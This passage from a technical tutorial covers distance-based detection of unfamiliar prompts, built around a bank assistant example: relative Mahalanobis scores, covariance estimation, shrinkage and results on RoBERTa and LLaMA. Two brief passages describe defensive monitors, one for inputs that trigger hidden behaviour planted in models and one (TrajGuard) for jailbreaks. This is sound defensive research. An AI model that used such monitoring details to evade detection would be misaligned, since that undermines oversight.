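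The background Gaussian, fitted to both classes together, has almost the same mean and variance as the class Gaussians in the 1,023 noise coordinates. Subtracting the background distance cancels the contribution of those coordinates and leaves a score of about 0 for familiar vectors and about 56 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC rose to 1.

A real network behaved similarly, though less cleanly. Ren, Fort and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and tested it on pictures from the related CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar pictures stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked ordinary in the rest. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. With BERT, an older language model, and requests sorted by intent, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT on the familiar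 requests, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the shared variation. Subtraction helped most before fine-tuning, which is the situation of an operator who uses an open model without further training.

Subtracting the background distance can also remove useful signal. In the hand-worked example with four reference points, suppose that the background set has the same mean, (20, 0), but a variance of 100 in both coordinates. The relative distances are then 1 − 1 = 0 for A, 25 − 0.25 = 24.75 for B and 3.24 − 3.24 = 0 for C. C is no longer suspicious, because background text varies as much as the reference set does in the first coordinate. This is right if that coordinate encodes something like length. But the relative distance can miss prompts that are far from both sets. For example, a vector at (−1000,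 0) also scores 0. In practice the background usually varies more than the reference set in most directions, which protects against this, but a system could also run the plain distance with a high threshold.

### The relative distance for generated text

Unlike a classifier, a summariser or chat assistant has no classes to compare with the training data as a whole. Ren, Luo and colleagues adapted the relative score in 2022 by taking the background from outside the training data. Their summariser, PEGASUS, has an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. They averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over the article's tokens, then fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and a background Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages. For an English–French translation model, they used 100,000 sentence pairs for each Gaussian.

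They then measured how well each score separated BBC articles from other sources. The comparison includes a nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1,000 and a simple linear classifier that they trained to tell BBC articles from web pages. The AUROCs were:

| Source of the unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.997 |
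| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.743 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.998 |

Subtracting the background distance helped with the other news sources but hardly at all with dialogue, where the plain distance already worked. The neighbour score was erratic, but Ren, Luo and colleagues took its settings from the image experiments and acknowledge that others might suit text better. The classifier separated the sources best, but its scores for the other news articles and the dialogues largely overlapped. The relative distance placed those news articles between the familiar articles and the dialogues, which helps a system designed to answer moderately unfamiliar prompts.

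The two methods are closely related. If the reference set and the background had the same covariance matrix *S*, the squared terms in *x* would cancel and leave

*r*(*x*) = 2(*μ*₀ − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *x* + a constant,

a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is also what a linear classifier computes. The relative distance differs because it estimates a separate covariance for each set.

Ren, Luo and colleagues also computed the scores on the model's own summaries. They used human-written summaries of BBC articles as the reference and the model's summaries of web pages as the background. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the plain distance now reached 0.944 and the relative distance 0.958. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model, scored 0.424, worse than guessing. It still helped to predict summary quality. Over familiar and unfamiliar sources together, the rank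 correlation with human ratings was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative distance on the summaries, and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks.

Subtracting the background distance did not always help. On legal texts, the translation model's AUROC was 0.389 with the relative distance and 0.511 with the plain distance. The relative distance's AUROC fell to 0.269 when the background came from C4 sentences instead of another web collection. The model translated the legal texts better than any others, with an automatic quality score of 0.781, compared with 0.674 on held-out text from its own training source. The low distances were therefore a poor guide to where the texts came from but a fair guide to how well the model would translate them.

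These experiments used averages over tokens in encoder-decoder models. Ren, Luo and colleagues expected the method to carry over to decoder-only models but did not test this. They also had far more data relative to the size of the vectors than most operators will. They had 100,000 examples for 512 coordinates in the translation model, while the bank has 5,000 for 4,096. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims, without testing it, that the relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions because correlations become hard to estimate.

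### Several topics in one reference set

The bank's customers ask about cards, balances, fees and mortgages, and the vectors for these topics probably form several clusters. A single mean would fall between the clusters, where there may be no prompts.

The hand-worked example already has this flaw, because its points form two groups, around (10, 0) and (30, 0). A prompt at (20, 0) is at least 10 units from every reference point, yet its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the score for the most familiar prompt possible. Fitting one Gaussian to both groups also treats the gap between them as ordinary variation, which is why the variance in the first coordinate is 100. Each further topic stretches the Gaussian in another direction, until it covers many questions that no customer has ever asked.

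Using a separate mean for each class fixes this if the topics are labelled. Suppose that each group had more points and a variance of 1 in both coordinates around its own mean. The prompt at (20, 0) would then score 10²/1 = 100 from either mean, C would score 8²/1 = 64 from the closer one, and A would score 0. Ren, Fort and colleagues found that a single Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.529 on the CIFAR-100 classifier, while class means reached 0.749. In the reverse test, with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the single Gaussian reached 0.838 and class means reached 0.885, so the gap was smaller with fewer classes.

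Without labels, a clustering algorithm can group the reference vectors, and the system can treat each cluster as a class. The bank might also want to give each topic its own covariance matrix, since questions about mortgages may vary more than questions about card activation. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains two problems with this. First, distances to different topics are no longer comparable, because a topic with a wide spread gives small distances to almost everything. To correct for this, the system must add the logarithm of the determinant of each topic's covariance matrix, a measure of its spread, to the squared distance to that topic. Second, an estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. With ten topics of 500 questions each, the bank would have far fewer examples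 per topic than the 4,096 coordinates. A shared matrix uses all 5,000 questions, which are just enough to make it invertible but too few to estimate it well.

The shared covariance matrix also fails when each class has only one example. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with one example per class and used a reference set of the same size. Each example was then its own class mean, which left no variation to estimate, and the Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.5 on all four datasets. The cosine score, which needs no covariance, ranged from 0.905 to 0.991.

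Class means make it easy to add a topic later. Lee and colleagues compute the new topic's mean and blend its covariance into the shared matrix with a weight of 1/(*C* + 1), where *C* is the number of existing classes. The bank's eleventh topic would get a weight of 1/11 however few questions the bank had collected for it, so with only a handful of questions the bank would do better to add the mean and leave the matrix unchanged.

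Neighbour scores need no topic labels because they compare each new prompt only with the reference prompts nearest to it, and the system adds a topic by storing its vectors. They also don't assume that each topic is Gaussian, which Sun, Ming and colleagues consider less realistic when there are many classes. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the neighbour score had an FPR95 of 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for class-wise Gaussians. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar gap in text when they split news headlines by topic into familiar and unfamiliar halves. On RoBERTa without fine-tuning, the neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.816, and the Mahalanobis distance with class means reached only 0.550. But neighbour scores can fail on rare topics. If the bank sets *k* to 10 and only six customers have ever asked about power of attorney, the tenth neighbour of a seventh such question belongs to another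 topic. That neighbour may be so far away that the assistant declines a question it should answer.

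## Estimating the covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variances of the reference set, so errors in the estimated covariance matrix *S* directly affect the score. These errors are large for vectors as long as those of Llama-3-8B. With *D* = 4,096 coordinates, *S* contains 4,096 variances and 8,386,560 covariances, or 8,390,656 numbers to estimate. The bank's 5,000 questions supply about 20 million measurements, fewer than three for each number.

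The obstacle to estimating the covariance matrix is a shortage of reference prompts, not computing time. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that a desktop processor estimated a covariance matrix for 10,000 coordinates in a few minutes at most.

### Fewer prompts than coordinates

If the bank has only 1,000 reference prompts, their differences from the mean span at most 999 directions, because the differences add up to zero. The rank of *S* is therefore at most 999, and the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,097 directions. This means *S* has no inverse, and the distance can't be computed because it divides by the variance in each direction.

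When the covariance matrix can't be inverted, software usually uses a pseudoinverse or a ridge. A pseudoinverse leaves out the directions with zero variance. A ridge adds a small number ε to the variance in every direction, so each term of the distance becomes ℓⱼ²/(λⱼ + ε).

Adding a third coordinate to every vector in the hand-worked example, with a value of 0 for all four reference prompts, shows the difference. Prompt B from before is now at (20, 5, 0). E, a new kind of prompt, is at (20, 0, 5). F, at (20, 0, 0.3), is an ordinary bank question with a slight variation that a sample of four prompts was too small to capture.

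| Squared distance | B | E | F | Highest reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ridge, ε = 0.01 | 24.8 | 2,500 | 9 | 1.99 |
| Ridge, ε = 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 0.09 | 1.49 |

The pseudoinverse gives E a distance of 0, the most familiar score possible, because E differs from the reference set only in a direction in which the reference set doesn't vary. New kinds of prompt may well differ in such directions. The small ridge flags E but also the harmless F, because dividing by 0.01 multiplies every squared difference in the third coordinate by 100. The larger ridge gets all three right but halves B's score. We can't tell from the reference set that 1 is a better choice than 0.01, because the set has no variation in the third coordinate.

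With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the scores of the reference prompts themselves become useless. Under the pseudoinverse they all get the same squared distance, (*n* − 1)²/*n* = 998, unless some vectors are exact combinations of others, because dividing by the variances moves the prompts to the corners of a regular figure. If the true covariance is the identity matrix (variance 1 in every direction and no correlations), a new familiar prompt averages only about 323, so it looks more familiar than the reference set, and a threshold of 998 would accept almost everything. Under the same assumption, a ridge of 0.01 makes new familiar prompts look far less familiar than the reference set. The 3,097 directions in which the reference prompts don't vary then add about 310,000 to the score of every new familiar prompt and nothing to the score of a reference prompt.

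A pseudoinverse probably also explains why Liu and colleagues got an AUROC of exactly 0.5 from LLaMA-7B with one example per class. The covariance matrix is then all zeros, and its pseudoinverse gives every prompt a distance of 0.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of the covariance estimate. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, on five examples of each of 12 kinds of request to a voice assistant. They then kept the model fixed and changed only the number of examples used to estimate *S*. With the 60 training examples, the AUROC was 0.850 and the detector accepted 75.4% of the unfamiliar requests at the 95% threshold. With 30,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.989 and the detector accepted 4.9%, so the hidden states already contained enough information to separate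 familiar from unfamiliar requests.

Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples, even though 400 is too few to make a 768-by-768 covariance matrix invertible. Apparently, far fewer than 768 directions in the fine-tuned model's activations matter for this task. More directions may matter in a model without fine-tuning, such as the bank's.

### More prompts than coordinates

Once *n* exceeds *D*, *S* normally has an inverse, but the estimated variances are too spread out. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the size of the error. If the true covariance is the identity and both *n* and *D* are large, the eigenvalues of *S* spread over the range

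(1 − √(*D*/*n*))² to (1 + √(*D*/*n*))²

With 10,000 prompts, √(4,096/10,000) is 0.64, so the estimated variances run from 0.13 to 2.69 although every true variance is 1. The direction with the smallest estimate gets nearly eight times its proper weight in the distance.

The errors favour the reference prompts, because *S* fits their chance variations as well as their real ones. Their average squared distance is always *D*, whatever the data look like (if *S* divides by *n*):

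(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*) = trace(*S*⁻¹*S*) = *D*

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *S*⁻¹*S* is the identity, with 4,096 ones on its diagonal.

To see what happens to a new prompt, take one reference prompt with squared distance *q* out of the set and recompute *S* without it. The standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after such a removal shows that the prompt's squared distance rises to about

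*q* / (1 − *q*/*n*)

For an average prompt, *q* = 4,096, and with *n* = 10,000 the result is 4,096/0.5904, or about 6,940. Nothing in this step requires Gaussian data. For Gaussian data there is also an exact expectation, which follows from the Wishart distribution (the distribution of covariance matrices computed from random samples):

*D* (1 + 1/*n*) (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *D* − 2)

This also gives about 6,940. The result holds for any Gaussian reference set, whatever its covariance, because stretching or rotating all the vectors changes *S* to match, so the distances stay the same.

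The threshold must therefore be set using prompts that were not used to estimate *S*. With 10,000 reference prompts, a threshold that accepts 95% of them would be about 4,210, and the assistant would decline almost every new customer question.

Correcting the threshold doesn't fix the ranking of prompts, though. Estimation error multiplies the true gap in squared distance between an unfamiliar prompt and the average familiar one by 1/(1 − *D*/*n*) on average, but it multiplies the standard deviation of the familiar scores by that factor to the power 1.5. Measured in standard deviations, the gap therefore shrinks to √(1 − *D*/*n*) of its true size.

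| Reference prompts | Range of estimated variances | Average for new familiar prompts | Gap of 400, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 to 3.63 | 22,700 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 6,940 | 3.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.51 to 1.65 | 4,460 | 4.2 |
| Covariance known exactly | 1 | 4,096 | 4.4 |

The bank's 5,000 questions are in the worst row. If the bank held out 1,000 of them to set the threshold, the remaining 4,000 would be fewer than the 4,096 coordinates, and *S* would have no inverse. The formula *q*/(1 − *q*/*n*) avoids this problem by giving a held-out score for every reference prompt without refitting, but the bank would still be using a poor estimate of the covariance matrix.

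The quality of the estimate depends on *D*/*n*, the ratio of dimensions to samples, so papers that report success with a small sample can mislead. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) found 1% of the training data sufficient to estimate the mean and covariance for their ImageNet experiments. But 1% of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, and ResNet-152, one of their image classifiers, has 2,048 coordinates in its last layer. At the same ratio, Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, would need about 25,600 prompts.

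### Shrinkage

Shrinkage blends *S* with a simpler matrix. The usual choice is the identity matrix *I* multiplied by the average variance *m* = trace(*S*)/*D*:

*S*_α = (1 − α) *S* + α *m* *I*

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + α*m*, which pulls the smallest up and the largest down. In the identity example with 5,000 prompts and α = 0.1, the smallest estimated variance rises from 0.009 to 0.108. This reduces the weight on the corresponding direction from 111 times its proper value to about 9 times. A ridge is nearly the same, but its size does not adapt to the scale of the data.

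Ledoit and Wolf proposed a formula that computes α from the reference set. It minimises the expected squared error between *S*_α and the true covariance:

α = min(1, *b*²/*δ*²), where

*δ*² = ‖*S* − *mI*‖² and *b*² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ ‖(*z*ᵢ − *μ*)(*z*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ − *S*‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. *b*² estimates how far *S* is from the true covariance matrix, based on the variation among individual prompts, and *δ*² measures how far *S* is from the simple target. If *S* is noisy and the target is close, α approaches 1.

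Language models create a problem for both formulas because a few of their coordinates are very large. For example, if a model had ten coordinates with a variance of 10,000 and 4,086 with a variance of 1, all uncorrelated, the average variance *m* would be 25.4, although no coordinate has a variance near that. With α = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 ends up at 3.44, and one with variance 0.1 would end up at 2.63. The second direction should have ten times the weight of the first in the distance, but it gets only 1.3 times the weight. Even this modest-looking α removes most of the differences among ordinary directions.

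The Ledoit–Wolf formula fails in the opposite way. With 5,000 prompts it would give α ≈ 0.0024, because the ten large variances dominate the squared error and are already well estimated in relative terms. The smallest ordinary eigenvalue rises only from 0.009 to 0.069, so its direction still gets more than 14 times its proper weight. The formula minimises error in *S*, but the distance uses *S*⁻¹, in which the smallest variances count most. Standardising each coordinate before estimating *S* largely removes the problem. In the invented model every variance would then be 1, α would be close to 1, and the estimate would be almost exactly right.

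Talur and colleagues compared estimators directly. They again fine-tuned RoBERTa, using five or ten examples per class and a new training set for each of 20 repetitions. They fixed α at 0.1 instead of tuning it. The familiar data were various requests to digital assistants. The table also includes a diagonal matrix, which keeps only the variances.

| Familiar data | Examples | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
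|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

All of the corrections are far better than the pseudoinverse when examples are scarce. The study can't show which is best, because the differences between them are much smaller than the variation from one training set to the next (about 0.03 in the first three rows).

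The CLINC150 results are harder to explain. For identity covariance, theory predicts that the pseudoinverse does worst when the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates. Here there were 750 examples and 768 coordinates, yet the pseudoinverse came within 0.005 of shrinkage. The fine-tuned vectors probably vary too unequally across directions for that prediction to hold. The number of classes also limits every method here. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of familiar classes from 3 to 20, the distance from an unfamiliar request to the closest class mean fell by 20%, which no covariance estimate can undo.

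### A diagonal matrix

Setting all covariances to zero leaves only the 4,096 variances to estimate. The distance becomes a sum of squared standardised differences:

*d*²(*x*) = Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *μ*ₖ)²/*σ*ₖ²

A diagonal covariance matrix has an inverse as long as no coordinate is constant, and two hundred prompts are enough to estimate each variance to within about 10%. Talur and colleagues multiply the matrix by a factor β, which rescales every distance equally and so can't change the AUROC.

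A diagonal covariance matrix ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose that two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A prompt at (2, 2) from the mean fits that pattern, and one at (2, −2) breaks it. The full matrix gives them squared distances of about 4 and 800, while the diagonal matrix gives both 8. The diagonal matrix also counts a single source of variation many times when many coordinates share it. If length affects 500 coordinates, one unusually long question produces 500 large terms.

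*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* tests a distance-based detector on decoder-only models, including Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. The method uses a diagonal covariance matrix for the changes between neighbouring layers, which it can estimate from only 200 clean examples. This gives one distance per layer, and a second Mahalanobis distance combines the 32 layer scores. Only the second step uses a full covariance matrix, which has 528 numbers to estimate, compared with about eight million for a full matrix over 4,096 coordinates. The method still applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to this smaller matrix. On inputs that trigger hidden behaviour planted in training, the detector missed an average of 0.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B and 4.2% for Llama-3-8B. The Llama-3-8B figure excludes one model that also misbehaved on clean inputs.

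These results show that a diagonal distance can work at this size with very few examples. The method did not use a shrunken full matrix on the individual layers, so the results don't establish which of the two works better. Detecting planted triggers is also a different task from detecting off-topic questions.

The study also shows how hard it is to remove the bias in favour of reference prompts. To set its threshold, the method leaves out each calibration example in turn, re-estimates the Ledoit–Wolf matrix from the other 199 and scores the left-out example. The target was a false alarm rate of 10% on clean inputs, but in the tests with planted triggers the four models' average rates ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. The study attributes the excess to chance variation with 200 examples. Another possible cause is that the procedure, as described, re-estimates only the second matrix. The means and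 standard deviations of the 4,096 coordinates still include the left-out example, so its layer scores are slightly too low. This would raise the false alarm rate for every model, as happened.

A compromise is to rotate the vectors onto their principal components, the eigenvectors of *S*, and use a diagonal covariance matrix in the rotated coordinates. These coordinates are uncorrelated over the whole reference set, so a single Gaussian loses nothing by ignoring correlations, but they can still be correlated within individual classes. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) varied the number of components and compared models with full and diagonal covariance matrices for each class. The full model stopped improving at 128 components, and the diagonal models did considerably better, especially on near shift, where they also beat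 a single full matrix shared by all classes at every number of components. Estimating fewer parameters helped more than modelling the correlations, although the full model's weakness may partly come from its prior on large covariance matrices.

### Keeping the largest or the smallest directions

Another way to estimate less is to keep only the *k* directions in which the reference set varies most and leave out the rest:

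*d*²(*x*) = ℓ₁²/λ₁ + … + ℓₖ²/λₖ

The argument for keeping only the top *k* directions is that the others have tiny eigenvalues, so dividing by them magnifies differences that are mostly noise. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing *k* without any unfamiliar data. The rule adds up the eigenvalues from the largest down and stops when the sum reaches 95% of the total variance. If the eigenvalue at that point is below 1% of the largest, the rule continues to 99%, since the remaining directions then contribute little noise.

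They tested the rule on three CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions. They used only the image encoders, with 512 to 768 coordinates. The familiar data were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and microscope images of breast cancer tissue. With no fine-tuning, the shortened distance had a higher AUROC than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gains were substantial only on ImageNet, where the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on far shift and by 0.02 to 0.03 on near shift. On the other three datasets, the gain never exceeded about 0.01.

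CIFAR has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has over a million, so their covariance matrices were already well estimated, and the gains must come mainly from dropping directions that carry no useful information about the task. A shortened distance should help more when prompts are scarce, because it leaves out the smallest eigenvalues, which are the worst estimated, but these experiments don't test that.

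In the invented model, the ten large coordinates hold 96% of the total variance, so the 95% rule would keep them and discard the other 4,086. The score would then depend entirely on coordinates that may have nothing to do with the subject of a prompt. The bank should standardise first here too. Even then, as with the pseudoinverse in the earlier example, a prompt that is unusual only in the discarded directions scores as familiar.

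*TrajGuard* (2026) combines two of these remedies to detect jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to break its rules. It monitors a language model's hidden states while the model writes its answer, projects them onto principal components, then shrinks the covariance matrices it estimates in the smaller space.

It can also make sense to keep the directions with the least variance instead, because unfamiliar requests can stand out there. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 15,000 examples to classify the 150 intents in CLINC150. The class means ended up almost at right angles to one another, and each familiar request lay close to its class mean, with an average cosine of 0.96, so the familiar data filled roughly 150 of the 768 directions. Unfamiliar requests had unusually large values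 in the remaining directions, where familiar ones hardly varied.

Podolskiy and colleagues compared the usual distance with two variants that other researchers had proposed. The partial distance starts the sum at the *N*-th direction, and so leaves out those with the largest variance:

*d*²(*x*) = ℓ_N²/λ_N + … + ℓ_D²/λ_D

The marginal distance replaces the class means with one mean for all the familiar data. On CLINC150 the usual distance had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's highest class probability. All the variants performed about equally well, and far better than the Euclidean distance. When Podolskiy and colleagues cut the amount of training data, the partial and marginal variants were more stable. The marginal distance was the most stable, as its performance fell the least.

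The pattern in the small directions disappeared when they used RoBERTa without fine-tuning, so it only weakly supports the partial distance in the bank's case. Other evidence on where unfamiliar inputs stand out is mixed. In the CIFAR-100 classifier of Ren, Fort and colleagues, unfamiliar pictures differed in the directions with the largest variance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the most informative changes between layers in decoder-only models are in coordinates that vary little on clean inputs. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adds that strong separation in the embedding space does not always improve detection. Small directions are also risky when prompts are scarce, because their variances are the least reliable part of *S*, and many of them are zero when there are fewer prompts than coordinates.

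### Stray prompts in the reference set

Shrinkage and the other remedies deal with too little data, but the reference set may also contain prompts that don't belong there. Suppose 50 of the bank's 5,000 questions are about medicines, and they lie 30 units from the others in a direction where genuine bank questions have a variance of 1. These 50 prompts raise the estimated variance in that direction to 9.9. The ibuprofen question, also 30 units away, then adds only 89 to the squared distance instead of 900. With an exactly known covariance, the scores of familiar prompts have a standard deviation of about 90, so the question's contribution falls from about ten standard deviations to about one.

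Robust estimators are designed for this. The minimum covariance determinant method finds the tightest group containing a fixed share of the prompts, say 75%, by choosing the group whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It then computes the mean and covariance from that group alone. The group must contain more prompts than there are coordinates, because otherwise every determinant is zero and the method can't choose between groups. For the bank, 75% is 3,750 prompts, which is too few.

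A common remedy is to first reduce the vectors to perhaps 100 coordinates with kernel PCA. Kernel PCA works from a table of similarities between reference prompts, which lets it follow curved patterns, whereas ordinary principal component analysis finds straight directions in the original coordinates. The size of the table depends on the number of prompts, not the number of coordinates. The minimum covariance determinant method can then estimate the covariance matrix from far more prompts than coordinates.

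With the usual Gaussian similarity, all vectors very far from the reference set land on nearly the same point in the reduced space, because their similarity to every reference prompt is close to zero. A prompt from a completely foreign domain may therefore score no higher than a mildly unusual one. Choosing the tightest group also can't distinguish stray prompts from rare but legitimate ones. It may exclude every question on a rare topic such as power of attorney, and the assistant would then decline the next question on that topic.

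Talur and colleagues also call their estimators robust, but they mean that the estimates stay stable with few examples. Shrinkage does not help identify the 50 medical questions.

### Borrowing data from other prompts

The bank can also enlarge the sample instead of simplifying the matrix. The class-wise version described earlier shares one covariance across all topics, so it uses every labelled question. The marginal version needs no labels, so the bank could also add unlabelled questions from its logs. The experiment by Talur and colleagues with 30,000 examples shows how much this can help when each class mean comes from only five examples. But they point out that a new assistant has no such logs, and that unlabelled text from the right domain is hard to get before launch.

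General text is easy to get. One can use its covariance matrix *S*₀ as the target for shrinkage, in place of the identity matrix:

*S*_α = (1 − α) *S* + α *S*₀

*S*₀ has the advantage over a scaled identity matrix of containing real correlations between coordinates, including those from length and punctuation. The drawback is that general text varies most in the directions that separate one subject from another. Suppose that in the direction from banking to medicine, bank questions have a variance of 1, general text has a variance of 25, and the ibuprofen question lies 5 units from the bank mean. The question adds 25 to the squared distance if we use the bank's own variance, but only 1.9 if we use an equal blend, which has a variance of 13. Giving *S*₀ more weight therefore makes the score less sensitive to a change of subject.

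### Choosing an estimator for 4,096 coordinates

The three studies that compare versions of the distance all used encoders whose vectors have far fewer dimensions than Llama-3-8B's. Podolskiy and colleagues and Talur and colleagues used text encoders fine-tuned on the familiar classes, and Bolluyt and Comaniciu used image encoders. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* and *TrajGuard* use the hidden states of decoder-only models, but they show only that particular methods can work, not which estimator is best. An operator with a model the size of Llama-3-8B therefore has good reason to avoid the pseudoinverse but little evidence for choosing among the alternatives.

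The bank can still compare estimators on its own questions, without any unfamiliar prompts. It splits the 5,000 questions into five parts, fits each candidate to four of them, and scores the fifth, rotating until every part has been scored once. For each candidate it computes

log det *S*_α + the average squared distance of the held-out questions

A lower result means that the fitted Gaussian assigns a higher probability to new bank questions. Without the determinant term, a larger matrix would always give a lower result, because it makes every distance smaller. In the identity example with 5,000 reference prompts, the result is about 4.9 per coordinate without shrinkage and 1.0 with full shrinkage. The same comparison works for diagonal matrices, different choices of α, and blends with general text. It does not work for a distance that drops directions, because that distance doesn't give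 a probability for the whole vector.

The comparison favours the matrix that best describes familiar prompts, which may not be the one that best detects unfamiliar ones. The bank could test detection more directly with a few hundred off-topic questions, taking the same precaution as in choosing a layer.

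## Detecting prompts from another domain without training

Before 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on the familiar data before measuring distances, because they expected the extra training to adapt the vectors to that data. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether this step is necessary. Skipping it would save an operator money and the work of maintaining a second version of the model.

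### RoBERTa on nine pairs of datasets

Uppaal and colleagues used the first token's vector, which has 768 coordinates, from the penultimate layer of the base version of RoBERTa. In seven of the nine tests, the reference set was the 11,314 training posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics. In the eighth, it was long film reviews from IMDB. For the ninth, they split a collection of HuffPost news items by topic, so that familiar and unfamiliar items came from the same source.

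They computed the nearest-neighbour score and the Mahalanobis distance on the frozen model, whose weights stay as the developer released them. They compared the results with those of four fine-tuning methods, one from earlier work. The Mahalanobis distance used a separate mean for each class, so it needed topic labels even though the model needed no training.

The table gives the FPR95, so lower is better. The last column is the best result from any fine-tuning method with either score.

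| Reference set | Unfamiliar texts | Neighbours, frozen | Mahalanobis, frozen | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0% | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | HuffPost news items | 0% | 0% | 21.9% |
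| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (long film reviews) | 1.9% | 1.2% | 14.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 21.0% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| HuffPost, half the topics | HuffPost, other topics | 84.5% | 93.9% | 46.5% |

The frozen model did better than every fine-tuned model in the first eight rows. In the last row, the split news collection, it did much worse. Its neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.925 for the best fine-tuned model.

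Both results follow from how the frozen model arranges texts. The average vectors of the 20 newsgroup topics were only 1.5 degrees apart, and a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from its topic's average. The collection therefore formed one tight cluster, and the other datasets formed clusters elsewhere. After fine-tuning for one pass through the data, the topic averages were 91 degrees apart, and posts lay about 20 degrees from their topic's average. Texts from other datasets then often fell between the topics, where they were harder to tell apart from familiar posts.

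The tight cluster is a disadvantage when the unfamiliar texts come from the same source. In the frozen model, unfamiliar news items were on average only 0.14 degrees farther from the nearest topic average than familiar ones were. After one pass of fine-tuning, the difference was 12.2 degrees. But fine-tuning for longer eventually made far shift harder to detect. With one method, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on newsgroups against RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

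### LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion weights

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with frozen LLaMA models of four sizes, using the last token's vector. For far shift, they used 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 as reference sets and texts from six or seven other datasets as the unfamiliar texts. For near shift, they used the earlier split of CLINC150's banking intents and split the travel requests in the same way. The table gives the AUROC, with the FPR95 in brackets.

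| Reference set | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far) | Mahalanobis | 0.991 (0%) | 0.992 (0%) | 0.994 (0.3%) | 0.991 (0.7%) |
| 20 Newsgroups (far) | Mahalanobis | 0.997 (0%) | 0.996 (0.6%) | 0.995 (0.5%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| Banking (near) | Mahalanobis | 0.896 (56.8%) | 0.905 (40.8%) | 0.895 (47.2%) | 0.951 (25.5%) |
| Banking (near) | Cosine | 0.891 (58.7%) | 0.903 (51.4%) | 0.910 (42.4%) | 0.956 (20.0%) |
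| Travel (near) | Mahalanobis | 0.895 (68.0%) | 0.942 (48.5%) | 0.926 (45.8%) | 0.959 (18.2%) |
| Travel (near) | Cosine | 0.887 (73.8%) | 0.922 (73.0%) | 0.928 (52.3%) | 0.976 (7.6%) |

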